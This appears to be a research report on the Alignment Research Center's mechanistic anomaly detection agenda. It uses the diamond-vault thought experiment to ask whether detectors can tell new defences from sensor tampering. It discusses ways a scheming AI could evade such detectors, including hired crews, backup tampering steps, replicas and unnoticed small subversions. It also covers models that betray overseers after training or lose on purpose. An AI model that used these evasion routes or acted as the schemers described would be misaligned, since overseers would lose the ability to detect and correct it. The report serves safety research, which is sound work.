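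If the system was always trying to make the diamond appear safe, the overseer also has to ask how she knows that her clean training set is clean. Xu suggested comparing the trained policy with one with random weights, whose actions are too incoherent to hack all the sensors. He thought things would be simpler with a model that only predicts. Filan pointed out that this assumes the model really is predicting and isn't trying to fool anyone. Xu agreed that the assumption is unrealistic in many cases.

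The rule can still work when a single cause affects both sensors. Christiano's graph already treats tampering as one such cause, and the detector can drop its joint effect because that effect is rare in training. If a joint fault is more common, tampering that produces the same fault can go undetected. Suppose a power surge makes both sensors show a diamond on 1 in 500 of the nights when the diamond is absent. Joint faults then make up about 0.2% of the training effect, but a threshold of 99.9% lets the detector drop at most 0.1%, so a thief who reproduces the surge will go undetected.

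A fake diamond with the right look and weight is a greater problem. The latest cause that the camera and the plate share may be only an object on the pedestal that looks and weighs like a diamond, and the fake is one. The detector can't drop the link from that object to the two readings, because the link explains why they agreed in training. The strict view catches the swap because its normal explanation includes the original arrangement of atoms persisting, which it did not. But the diamond's persistence is part of how it came to be there tonight, and Xu's formula allows that part of the explanation to be new.

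Xu counts a smuggled fake as an abnormal reason for a diamond to appear on camera, so he presumably expects a fuller set of sensors to rule it out. Christiano writes that the real world has a much richer set of relationships than one camera and one plate. A heat-conductivity probe, for example, would respond to a real diamond but not to a glass copy. The latest shared cause of all three readings would then be closer to "a real diamond is on the pedestal".

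This partly revives the arms race that Christiano hoped to avoid by not relying on extra sensors. But if the rule works, each new sensor adds more security than it would without the rule, because a robber could no longer use a separate trick for each sensor and would need a single object that produced the right readings on all of them.

### Better cameras and better observers

The formula also creates a new kind of false alarm, because an AI system may improve the link from the fact to the reading. Filan imagined two people who watch the camera feeds and judge whether everyone else is happy and healthy. A helpful system might keep them from falling ill, help them concentrate, or get them to talk to each other more. Their judgments would become more accurate and probably more closely correlated, but the reason for a good report would have changed. Filan worried that almost anything good an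 AI system does might improve the sensors, for example by making electronics more reliable.

Xu was not sure of the answer. As a baseline, he suggested having AI systems only protect people from outside threats, while people do all the work of designing better sensors and learning to interpret them. The systems could still help by supplying things that people have seen before. For example, people could ask for some iron or a strawberry to appear in front of them for the normal reason. He was less sure how they could ask for a better camera.

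In Xu's example of an upgrade, someone adds a sixth camera to a vault that has five. The detector's definition of a safe diamond refers only to the first five, so by default the system ignores the new camera when it chooses actions. To include it, the overseer collects a new clean training set in which all six cameras show the diamond, using the first five to check that it is really there. The detector then uses an explanation of the readings from all six. Xu thinks this should work if changes are slow and each one leaves some of the old sensors unchanged, though he hadn't thought it through and considered it largely outside his current scope. If someone replaced all the cameras at once, the overseer might be unable to check anything.

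The procedure takes time, which the owner may not have if a new defence affects the sensors as a side effect. For example, a shield against a meteor might darken the sky and change how people appear on every outdoor camera. The new set can also include any theft that has already fooled the first five cameras.

### A decoy on the pedestal

Suppose that the vault detects a coming robbery, moves the real diamond to a hidden safe and leaves a replica on the pedestal. (This example is the report's own.) The camera and the plate still show a diamond, but their readings now come from the replica. Xu's formula allows a new reason for the diamond's safety but not for the readings. The detector should therefore flag this case, which would be a false alarm because the real diamond is safe.

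The owner would probably still want to know, because the vault has protected the diamond in a way that leaves her unable to check on it. If someone empties the hidden safe tomorrow, neither reading will change.

The two-sensor rule also gives the same result for this defence as for a theft in which the robber leaves an identical replica. In both cases the same object sits on the pedestal and affects the camera and the plate in the same way. The cases differ in where the real diamond is, which no longer affects either sensor. The detector flags both cases if the explanation is specific enough to exclude replicas, and passes both if the explanation only requires something that looks and weighs like a diamond.

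Christiano proposed a test that researchers could adapt to study this. In a simulated grid, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras that report only colours. A robot has 200 time steps to push rocks and the diamond around before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The detector has to distinguish a diamond that stayed in place from a fake made of diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. A robot could also shut the real diamond behind rocks before arranging the same objects. The readings would then be the same as with the fake, but the diamond would be safe.

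Charlie Steiner's comment on the Alignment Research Center post describes a heist that a detector using this formula would miss. The thief makes a copy of the diamond, forges evidence that he swapped it for the one in the vault, and convinces the public that he holds the original. He then sells the copy, and the owner's diamond loses much of its value. The real diamond never moves, and every sensor shows it for the normal reason, so the detector has nothing to flag.

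### What ARC has supplied so far

All of this depends on an explanation that a detector can split into parts, with a separate term for the agreement between two sensors. In 2022 Christiano thought the two-sensor rule looked plausible for simple explanations of the kind ARC was then studying, but ARC had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work. He told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research focus than in this strategy. If the overall approach failed, he expected that to be because nobody could define explanations or find them for the behaviour that matters.

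The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on those two problems. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs and with about the same amount of computation. A footnote gives an example much like the two sensors. It has three independent switches, each on half the time, and a circuit that computes "(1 and 2) and (2 and 3)". If we treat the two brackets as unrelated, we estimate that the output is on ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 of the time. It is actually on 1/8 of the time, because switch 2 is in both brackets, just as both sensor readings depend on the same diamond.

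ARC wants such estimates to be "mechanistic". It has no formal definition, but a mechanistic estimate must not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose there is a simple reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If the network takes n-bit inputs, a mechanistic method would give only 100/2ⁿ until someone found a structural reason to expect 1 on the other inputs.

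By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method that was competitive with sampling on some problems involving random geometric shapes, as well as experimental results and a proof sketch for simple networks with random weights. These results don't yet give a detector a normal reason, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and the explanation π is empty in these problems. For trained networks, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on the narrow case of two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC has since started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

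In *Competing with sampling*, ARC also plans to train the vault against an anomaly detector. Developers would first make the cameras so robust that the vault could fool them only deliberately. They would then train the vault to avoid both visible disasters and cases that look fine for an unusual reason. This sketch has no separate step for allowing a new defence, and ARC says it leaves many details unexplained.

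David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, questioned the notion of explanation in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Some regularities have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" following "Barack" in text. If a detector may accept those as brute facts, it needs a principle that stops it from accepting "the model behaves well" as another. An ARC researcher who replied agreed that the objections were serious and listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the biggest.

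Another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, gave a more ambitious answer in the comments in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from a network's computation, taking only facts about its data as given. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find one explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. Researchers would then not have to decide in advance which behaviour deserves an explanation. But applying the two-sensor rule also requires a way to divide that explanation into parts and measure how much each part contributes on a single night, which the reply does not provide.

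Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) overview from 2026, that he "can't even begin to articulate" how mechanistic anomaly detection would work. He doubts that anyone else at ARC can explain it in detail, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the research programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks it less likely than not that finding such explanations for neural networks is at most slightly harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the work is going to fail, he expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

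## The view that tampering shows itself when a plan is half carried out

ARC also considered a test that deletes parts of a plan, predicts what the cameras would then show, and flags the plan if they would ever disagree, whether or not the plan is new. If an AI system carries out only half of an honest defence, the robber may take the diamond, but both cameras will then show an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of a plan to fool the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows none.

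David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the proposal in a post that LessWrong's page on ARC dates to 1 May 2025. ARC's researchers disagreed about how often they would need to distinguish harmless new defences from tampering, but they agreed that they needed a way to do so because ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case. Matolcsi thinks the proposal is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

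### Two cameras and two plans

The test requires a way to find out what the vault's predictor would forecast if a plan contained only some of its actions. This would be easy if plans were in English, since anyone could delete half the sentences. Matolcsi assumes the plans are in an internal code that people can't read.

Suppose a robber will come tonight and take the diamond if either the door or the skylight is open. The honest plan is to lock the door and then bolt the skylight. The tampering plan leaves both open and feeds old footage of the diamond to camera 1 and then to camera 2.

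| Actions kept | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show a diamond | Both cameras show a diamond |
| First only | Both show an empty pedestal | Camera 1 shows a diamond, camera 2 an empty pedestal |
| Second only | Both show an empty pedestal | Camera 1 shows an empty pedestal, camera 2 a diamond |
| Neither | Both show an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |

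The two plans give the same pictures when the system carries out all of the steps or none of them, so only the middle rows distinguish them. Under the honest plan, both cameras show whatever happens to the same diamond. Under the tampering plan, the system has to produce each false picture separately.

The test only works with sensors that can't disagree without tampering. A toy problem in Christiano's 2022 Alignment Research Center post shows how the test can fail. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and puts sensors on two of the cells. Normally a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, passes the first sensor and reaches the second exactly 200 steps later. An agent could fake this by sending in two separate gliders with the right timing. If we delete either glider from the agent's plan, only one sensor fires, as the test requires.

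But Christiano's honest plan is to clear the debris from between the sensors and then send a single glider. If we skip the clearing step, the glider passes the first sensor and may hit the debris before it reaches the second. If it does, again only one sensor fires, so a detector that treated this as a contradiction would flag the honest plan too. Two working cameras that watch one pedestal at the same moment don't have this problem.

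### A new defence on its first night

The strict view flags the plan to fill the corridor with foam as new. Suppose the plan has two actions, sealing the vents and releasing the foam. If the system omits either, the robber gets through and both cameras show an empty pedestal. The cameras agree for every subset of the actions, so the plan passes the first time the vault proposes it. A much stranger defence, such as a swarm of nanobots, should also pass the first time.

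The main advantage of the subset test over Christiano's earlier procedure is that it doesn't depend on how common each reason was in training. It can therefore pass a defence that never occurred in training and flag a trick that occurred often.

However, this approach also requires the predictor to forecast the results of half-completed plans that nobody would choose, such as feeding false footage to only one of two cameras. Its training data may include few examples of these, and a wrong forecast could cause a false alarm or missed tampering.

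The test also covers only tampering. Matolcsi points out that a treacherous system may not bother to fool the cameras if it knows people are no longer watching constantly. It could take the diamond, and the cameras would show an empty pedestal. The overseer would then have to rely on the forecast for the complete plan, which should show the theft if the predictor is accurate.

### How many half-plans there are

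The detector can keep or delete each action, so a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets. Two actions give 4 subsets, and twenty give 1,048,576. Fifty give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take more than 35,000 years to check at a thousand forecasts a second.

Matolcsi mentions this problem but isn't very worried about it, because he expects some efficient search to work. A simple case shows why. Suppose fooling each camera takes many steps, all of them necessary, and no step helps fool both cameras. Removing any one step restores one camera and leaves the other showing a false picture. For a plan of fifty actions, the detector then needs at most fifty forecasts, each omitting a different action.

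The search is harder when a plan contains backups. If it has two independent ways to fool each camera, deleting a single action may change nothing, so the detector has to try deleting pairs. Fifty actions have 1,225 pairs. With a third way to fool each camera, the detector has to try up to 19,600 triples. These numbers are still manageable, but the system that proposes plans may keep adding backups, even if nobody designs it to. If the vault discards every plan that fails the test, the remaining tampering plans will be those the detector's search doesn't cover.

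### One order to a hired crew

Tampering can also get past a detector that checks every subset. Suppose the vault's plan is a single message that pays a crew to make both cameras show a diamond. If the detector keeps the message, both cameras show a diamond, and if it deletes the message, the crew never comes and both show an empty pedestal. An honest plan to lock one door produces the same pattern.

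Splitting the order into several actions may not help. The plan might be to transfer the money, send the address and leave a side door open, but if any one of these steps is missing, the crew probably does nothing. Matolcsi raises the same problem for an AI system that builds a second AI to do the tampering.

A replica that looks right on both cameras passes for a similar reason. Without the action that puts it on the pedestal, both cameras show an empty pedestal.

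Christiano discussed delegated tampering in an earlier Alignment Research Center post, in connection with a different proposal. Building an outside agent to defeat the sensors is a simple action that can always work, however well people protect them. But he thought it was a mistake to abandon an approach early because of such cases, since separate tactics can often deal with them. Overseers could watch closely for signs of delegation and ask friendly systems to send out their own agents to defend the sensors. He accepted that any approach would eventually have to deal with these cases.

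That seems a sensible way to sequence the research, but the vault's owner can't simply forbid hiring, because an honest system may also need to hire guards and locksmiths. If she looks only at the hiring order, she may not be able to tell which kind of crew is coming.

### A defence that guards the cameras

The test can also flag an honest plan when somebody else is tampering. In Matolcsi's example, a robber wants to steal the diamond and hack the cameras to hide the theft. The AI system protects the diamond and guards every camera. If it carried out only half the plan, the robber could reach some of the cameras, and their pictures would no longer match those from the other cameras.

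Suppose a plan has three actions: lock the door, guard camera 1 and guard camera 2. Suppose also that the robber takes the diamond if the door is unlocked and feeds a picture of a diamond to any unguarded camera. If the plan includes the lock, both cameras show a diamond, whether each picture is real or fake. The table shows what happens without the lock.

| Guards kept | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
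| Both | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |
| Camera 1 only | Empty pedestal | False diamond |
| Camera 2 only | False diamond | Empty pedestal |
| Neither | False diamond | False diamond |

The cameras disagree for two of the eight subsets, so the detector flags a plan that would have protected both the diamond and the owner's view of it.

A plan that only locked the door would pass, because in this example both cameras show a diamond with or without the lock. A search that discards flagged plans would therefore favour the defence that lets the robber control the cameras. Doing nothing would also pass, because the detector would have no actions to delete, even though the robber would take the diamond and fool both cameras. So deleting the system's own actions produces a false alarm here and also misses a theft.

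According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged that the guarded cameras were a weak spot and had no solution. He considers this somewhat serious, but he worries more that nobody knows how to implement any of the proposal.

### Deleting reasons instead of actions

The suggested repair for the hired crew case is to delete parts of the explanation for why the plan makes the cameras show a diamond. That explanation might have separate steps for tampering with camera 1 and camera 2. If the detector deletes only the second step, camera 1 still shows a diamond but camera 2 doesn't. The same method might catch a robber who fools both cameras while the system does nothing, since the robber's tampering would be part of the explanation. It wouldn't obviously help with the guarded cameras, because the explanation of that defence has a separate step for each guard.

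The repair depends on how detailed the explanation is. Matolcsi gives the analogy of explaining why a shop will have food on its shelves tomorrow morning. He doesn't know where the staff buy the food or how they transport it, but he knows that stocking shelves is their job and that they are fairly competent. An explanation of the crew's work might likewise contain only one step, in which competent people do what the system paid them to do. Deleting that step affects both cameras, so the detector finds no disagreement.

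Matolcsi expects ARC to answer that the explanation only has to contain as much as the AI system knows, but he never understood how to make this precise. Even that may not be enough, because a system can hire a crew without knowing how the crew will do the job. The researcher who returned to ARC and replied to his objections in 2026 agreed that delegation creates uncertainty. If an AI system builds another one, both people and the first system will be unsure whether the second is aligned. On this researcher's account, ARC hopes to give AI researchers the same help with alignment techniques that it gives human ones, but it doesn't promise that an aligned system will align everything it builds.

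Matolcsi also asks what would happen if the detector deleted a fact such as "gravity is constant". An honest defence depends on gravity just as much as on the locks, so this fact belongs in the explanation. He says he has no idea whether the predicted picture would become incoherent without this fact.

The question is hard because deleting a fact has no obvious meaning. If we delete an action, we can suppose that nobody performs it. If we delete gravity, we might suppose that there is none, and the diamond could then drift off its pedestal in view of both cameras. Their images would still match, though the reading from a pressure plate under the diamond might not match them. Or we might only stop relying on gravity, and then we couldn't firmly predict what either camera would show, so our guesses about where each would show the diamond could easily differ.

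Some facts in an honest explanation concern only one camera, and these cause more trouble than facts about gravity. On a quiet night, camera 2 shows the diamond partly because light from the diamond reaches its lens. If the detector is allowed to delete that step, the remaining explanation accounts for the diamond on camera 1 but not on camera 2, so the detector would flag every quiet night.

So the detector needs a rule about which parts it may delete. Under the two-sensor rule in the Alignment Research Center post, which Matolcsi regards as a precursor of this proposal, whatever remains after the deletion must still account for nearly all of the sensors' agreement on the clean training set. This should protect gravity and the light that reaches camera 2, since ordinary nights depend on both. But it makes the result depend on the training set again, which deleting actions had avoided.

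Matolcsi acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the proposal. He thought there might be a sensible version based on explanations, and that the version based on actions might be a straw man, but he recalled that most of ARC's discussions involved something like deleting actions. As far as he knew, nobody had explored how explanations would work better. ARC still looked for unusual reasons in its work on anomaly detection, and he had the impression that it added the idea about half-finished tampering once it saw that the original proposal failed on unfamiliar events. He asked anyone who knew the history better to correct him.

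Matolcsi is more hopeful about cruder experiments that don't need a theory of explanation. Researchers could delete or alter parts of a plan at random, even if it is written in a code they can't read, and look for forecasts that contradict each other. They could also add noise to an AI system's internal activations, which some people call "getting the AI drunk", and see whether it reveals signs of tampering or deception. He thinks this is a very promising direction, but he doesn't see how it fits with the rest of ARC's programme.

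The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View*, doesn't mention half-finished plans in its short section on anomaly detection. It keeps the goal of detecting tampering, and says in a footnote that a working method might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody hacked the cameras.

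## The view that no usable line separates new defences from tampering

Sceptics doubt that a detector can learn from examples of normal nights which new events are harmless. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, defends this doubt with an example of an event far outside any likely training set.

A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal a diamond from a vault, and no nanobots appear in the AI system's training examples. The system builds its own swarm and shoots down every nanobot that has hold of the diamond, which falls back into place before it can leave the vault. The owner still has her diamond, and nobody has touched the cameras. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary between usual and unusual reasons for the diamond to appear safe that puts this battle, with its novel physics, on the usual side and a hacked camera on the unusual side.

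It is easy to draw a line between new defences and tampering after the fact. The diamond on the pedestal is the same one as yesterday, and its light reaches the lens in the ordinary way, so we could require those two things and ignore the rest. But the detector has only the training set, in which the diamond also never left its pedestal and nothing ever picked it up, so an explanation of the steady picture could rest on any of these facts.

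Christiano rules out the perfect replica because the swap was an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to end in the original arrangement of atoms. The battle is also an enormous disturbance, and somebody engineered it to end with the diamond in its original position. The stone does stay in one piece throughout the battle, but to use that difference, a detector would have to treat the stone's survival as essential and its position as incidental. It can't learn this from nights on which neither changed.

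Matolcsi doubts boundaries drawn from examples, but he thinks that deleting parts of a plan and looking for cameras that disagree might work in some cases. He therefore isn't claiming that harmless and harmful plans are indistinguishable.

### A slightly different drill

How much the nanobot case matters depends on how unusual a night must be before the detector flags it. According to Matolcsi, his colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector working only from examples would probably flag cases like this one. He expected constant false alarms, one whenever a robber brought a somewhat different type of drill. Others expected false alarms only when something more outlandish happened, as long as the AI system was otherwise harmless and left the sensors alone.

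A reasonable argument supports the more hopeful guess. Xu told Filan that the world is so varied that almost every input is new in some way, yet AI systems don't usually behave erratically. His admittedly vague explanation was that they abstract, and apply forms of reasoning that hold across many cases. A predictor that has learned how drills cut through steel may need only a new cutting speed to forecast what a faster drill will do. The mechanism would be the same, so the detector would not raise an alarm.

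But a small change to a drill can also change why a defence works. If every drill in training ran on mains power, for example, the vault could always stop one by cutting the electricity. That doesn't work on a battery-powered drill, so the vault drops a steel shutter it never used in training. A person would call this a slightly different drill, but in the predictor, a condition that held in every earlier robbery has failed, and the diamond is safe only because of the new defence. Christiano's procedure for dropping rare reasons would flag the shutter.

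Matolcsi is not sure that he and his colleagues really disagree. Nobody has anything close to a working algorithm, or an idea of what one would look like, so the number of false alarms it would raise is poorly defined. This weakens his forecast that false alarms would be constant as much as his colleagues' forecast that they would be rare. His complaint that nobody has given a reason to expect a good boundary to exist still stands.

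### When another model draws the line

ARC often assumes an easier problem, Safe Distillation, because people find it confusing to say what should count as an anomaly. A trusted model T solves tasks slowly, through long chains of written reasoning. Developers train a smarter model U to solve the same tasks much faster, but U may be a schemer that gives good answers only until it learns that training is over. A case is anomalous if U does something different from what T would have done. The detector must flag anomalous cases in about the time U takes, so it can't run T and compare.

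This removes the philosophical problem, because the battle is fine if T would also have fought the robber with nanobots. Matolcsi accepts that detection is possible in theory, because U was solving the same problems as T, so the right parts of U might predict T's answer. He is still very pessimistic about finding those parts.

Matolcsi's example is chess. U is a strong chess network, and T is minimax, which works through every possible continuation of the game and would take an exponentially long time. The two often choose the same move. ARC hoped to detect when U starts losing on purpose by matching pieces of U's computation with pieces of T's, but Matolcsi can't imagine what in a chess network would correspond to a step of minimax. He thinks realistic cases are about as bad, since U might answer in a single pass through its network while T reasons at length, searches the web and consults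 people.

The researcher who returned to ARC describes a different approach to chess in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now wants to predict from a network's structure how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a given opponent (by 96.2%, in the comment's illustration), and to do so more accurately than by playing a batch of games. This wouldn't require the network to match minimax. But the prediction would be an average over many games, and the detector has to pick out the one game that U throws.

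So even a perfectly clear definition of an anomaly would leave the sceptics with a case.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

The discussion so far covers only good behaviour produced by an unusual mechanism, but in his interview with Xu, Filan also worried about bad behaviour produced by a usual one.

Besides the AI commander facing its first mutiny, he gave the example of a person learning chess, who has to think about tempo and position for the first time. This counts as her usual reasoning if that reasoning is described broadly enough, for example as working out the goal and looking for moves that serve it. But such a description also fits a system that behaves well until it can take over.

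Matolcsi makes the same point about betrayal. If we define the usual reason that broadly, a schemer that betrays its overseers does so for its usual reason, because it has always taken whichever action best served its long-term power. During training, that meant being nice.

One case in the Alignment Research Center post involves no ill will. A predictor makes honest forecasts but suspects that it is inside a simulation built to influence predictors like it. Its forecasts are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it concludes that the people running the simulation are likely to introduce errors, and it forecasts those errors. Described broadly, it always reports what it expects to see. Christiano thinks the change should still count as an anomaly, for the same reasons a betrayal would.

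His reply to Vikrant Varma was that a sub-explanation can hold the decision to be honest at its training value. Such a sub-explanation, in which the model always decides to be honest, covers the good behaviour but not the betrayal. The detector needs only one permitted sub-explanation like this, so the reply works even though the broad description, "It always does what serves its power", explains both.

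In a loyal commander's training, the answer to "are my own troops rebelling?" was always no, so the detector flags the loyal commander as well as the schemer. The vault's harmless check on the year causes the same problem. Christiano's reply prevents the missed detection by accepting the false alarms of the strict view, but it doesn't help with the nanobot case.

### What the reply assumes

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three very difficult steps in the plan:

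1. Define what an explanation is.
2. Find sufficiently specific explanations for important behaviours.
3. Check whether a particular case happens because of a particular explanation.

Christiano's reply about the schemer depends on all three. ARC had some intuition about why the first and last should be possible, but no simple account of why anyone should be able to find the explanations.

To separate new defences from tampering, the detector needs the decision to be honest to appear as a part of the explanation that it can hold fixed while the rest stays in place. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Michael Winer warns that deception lies in how a network's components interact, not in any single component. The approach could still work, because the parts of an explanation don't have to be neurons. ARC would need to break the model down into simple pieces that also can't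 act in a coordinated way, and Winer says that many of its estimates combine terms that it can treat as uncorrelated. Nobody has yet done this for a model that makes anything like a decision to betray people.

The explanation also has to go deep enough to include the decision. If it takes "the model behaves well" as a brute fact, as Matolcsi feared, it contains no choice to hold fixed. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one commenter hoped that the search for explanations could run parallel to training. If a model deceives people intentionally, its deception comes from its own reasoning, so a search that treats as brute facts only what the model itself treats that way should also explain the deception. The objection in the thread was that scheming may not affect the model's performance. The search would have to explain scheming reliably while skipping countless other details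 that don't affect performance either.

The researcher who returned to ARC gave a better answer in 2026. ARC prefers explanations that start from simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and the model represents it with a tiny set of parameters. The fact that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so it makes a poor starting point. This gives a reason to accept the first fact without explanation but not the second. But the researcher adds that this isn't ARC's main focus, and that testing it will have to wait until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

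Christiano's reply also assumes that betrayal was rare or absent in training. Matolcsi thinks a schemer may already have committed small acts of subversion that nobody noticed, and that probably no training set is both diverse enough and clean enough to exclude them. If these acts make up more of the behaviour than the detector is allowed to leave unexplained, every permitted sub-explanation has to include some readiness to betray, and that readiness may also explain the large betrayal.

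### When the explanation outlives the diamond

Ramana Kumar's objection, in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, is about the connection between the predictor and the vault. He compares two explanations of why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond on the training set. The first, ɸ, is about the world: there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor is good at its job. The second, π, traces the forecast through the predictor's circuits and has little to do with real diamonds.

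The detector checks π rather than ɸ, which is what the owner cares about. Kumar worries that π may rely on circuits that only happened to behave like object permanence in training. These circuits could keep producing pictures of a diamond after ɸ stops being true. Varma added a highly capable robber. In his version, the predictor works by an "alien philosophy" whose notion of object permanence people wouldn't accept, and the robber exploits the difference.

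Christiano was happy to assume that the predictor's concepts are arbitrarily strange. But he denied that ɸ is an explanation in his sense, which would have to include which activations are correlated and why that leads to accurate forecasts, not just the claim that the predictor works. Above all, he asked for a concrete case, even one with made-up physics. It would specify what happens in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuits, and which explanation of them, would naturally cover both the ordinary night and the theft. He tentatively believed that no such case exists.

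We can try to construct such a case. Suppose the predictor represents permanence as whatever is on the pedestal continuing to look the same, even if it is not the same stone. If a robber replaces the diamond with an excellent fake, the usual circuits still predict the usual picture, and π still applies even though the diamond is gone.

But a predictor this crude would wrongly forecast the same picture if the robber had brought a bad fake. To forecast both swaps correctly, it has to represent the robber and the quality of the fake. The explanation of tonight's picture then includes the robber's skill, which a sub-explanation can leave out, so the detector raises a flag. If the predictor never represents the swap, it gets tonight's picture right by luck, and no method that examines its computation could have warned the owner. Christiano is less worried about predictors that are wrong, because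 developers can train them on the new data. Retraining wouldn't fix the lucky forecast, because nobody would find out about it.

*Is ELK enough?* comes closer to what he asked for. It imagines a "lazy" predictor for a scenario like the one in *The Matrix*, where a simulation replaces the real surroundings. The predictor reuses the variable that used to track the real diamond to track the simulated one, instead of creating a new variable. This saves effort and still gives accurate forecasts, but anyone who reads the variable will get an answer about the simulated diamond, not the real one. The post claims only that such a design doesn't look impossible, not that it is likely.

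The post also suggests a possible solution. The shortcut works only if the predictor represents that it is entering the simulation and won't leave, so one could query it about that instead. Christiano's procedure would presumably exploit the same fact. The predictor never entered a simulation in training, so a sub-explanation can hold "not in a simulation" fixed. The variable would then keep tracking the real diamond. If a thief has taken the diamond, this sub-explanation predicts an empty pedestal and fails to explain the picture, so the detector flags the case.

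The examples favour Christiano. His opponents offered types of failure, and the one worked-out design seems to contain the step that would expose it. But the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence, because it is hard to build one to a procedure whose central term has no definition. Christiano says that nobody can settle the question confidently until there is a satisfactory notion of explanation.

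### Whether the approach could fail a test

Kumar drew a harsher conclusion, though he said he wasn't very confident in it. He thought the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need three things to be true at once:

- The predictor correctly forecasts a diamond that looks safe.
- The predictor "knows" that the diamond isn't safe.
- The usual explanation of such forecasts still applies.

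Kumar argued that the last two conflict, because if the predictor knows about the theft, the usual explanation no longer applies. ARC seemed to him to have defined knowledge in terms of explanations and then declared the problem solved.

In response, Christiano separated the practical steps, any of which could fail, from a vaguer philosophical claim. The claim is roughly that if every small argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to a new input, the model doesn't know that anything weird is happening. He listed three ways to look for evidence against it:

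- Find a model that we would intuitively say knows the difference between two mechanisms, although no argument of the right kind separates them.
- Find a plausible case in which ordinary training produces a model with a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, although no such argument separates the plan from the normal reason. This doesn't use the word "know" at all.
- Once the method exists, try it on real models with planted triggers, tampered sensors or naturally distinct mechanisms.

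The second of these answers the charge of circularity, because we can recognise a plan to tamper without first deciding what the model knows, but the approach still can't be tested today. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that was effective across all its models and tasks, but its detectors compare a model's internal features and don't use explanations of ARC's kind. Christiano could fairly say that the result doesn't count against his claim, though Kumar could fairly complain that no available result tests it. Christiano himself describes a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge until the outcome of the first is known.

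The philosophical claim also covers only half of the dispute. If it is true, a detector can catch any tampering the model knows about, but it may still flag the nanobot battle. Kumar and Varma were looking for tampering that a detector would miss, so Christiano could answer them completely without answering Matolcsi.

Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". If ARC turned out to be right about how things work, he expected it to solve both the problem of new defences and the easier problem of a stable world. Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, but he put it at about 0% and left.

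## How finely a reason should be described

Whether a new defence counts as protecting the diamond for the same reason as an old one depends on how detailed the description of the reason is. The strict view requires a detailed description, because a loose one could let clever thefts through. Xu's formula requires detail only about what lies between the diamond and the cameras. Matolcsi doubts that any amount of detail will separate the good defences from the thefts.

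### Six rescues

Suppose the training examples include some robberies, and in each of them a thief with a crowbar failed to force the vault's steel lock. The diamond then survives six more nights, which get stranger as the list goes on. (The list is this report's own.)

1. The lock holds against another crowbar.
2. The lock holds against a drill.
3. A steel shutter holds against a crowbar.
4. The vault fills the corridor with foam, and the thief can't get through.
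5. The vault offers the thief money, and he goes home.
6. The thief picks up the diamond, and a device that works by unknown physics pulls it out of his hand and back onto the pedestal.

The table compares each rescue with the training robberies at three levels of description.

| Rescue | "This lock resisted this tool" | "A barrier stopped the thief" | "The diamond stayed put" |
|---|---|---|---|
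| 1. Another crowbar | Same | Same | Same |
| 2. Drill | Different | Same | Same |
| 3. Shutter | Different | Same | Same |
| 4. Foam | Different | Same | Same |
| 5. Money | Different | Different | Same |
| 6. Unknown physics | Different | Different | Different |

All three descriptions are true of every robbery in training, so we can't use those robberies to choose between them. A description can also be more or less detailed than those in the table. If it includes the weight of the crowbar, even the first rescue may count as new. If it includes only the fact that the cameras showed a diamond, it covers all six rescues and every theft that fools the cameras.

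The owner can't decide how finely to describe a reason by asking how strange a defence looks. If the device in the sixth rescue had put up an invisible wall, that strange defence would have been a barrier like the lock, whereas paying the thief is easily understood but involves no barrier. Even sorting cases by whether the diamond stayed put groups the sixth rescue with the swapped fake, since the diamond left its pedestal in both. Matolcsi's nanobot battle has the same problem.

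### Smith and the maple tree

Philosophers have argued about a similar choice since the late 1970s. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) object that any particular process belongs to endlessly many types. They don't discuss anomaly detection, and the comparison with the vault is this report's own.

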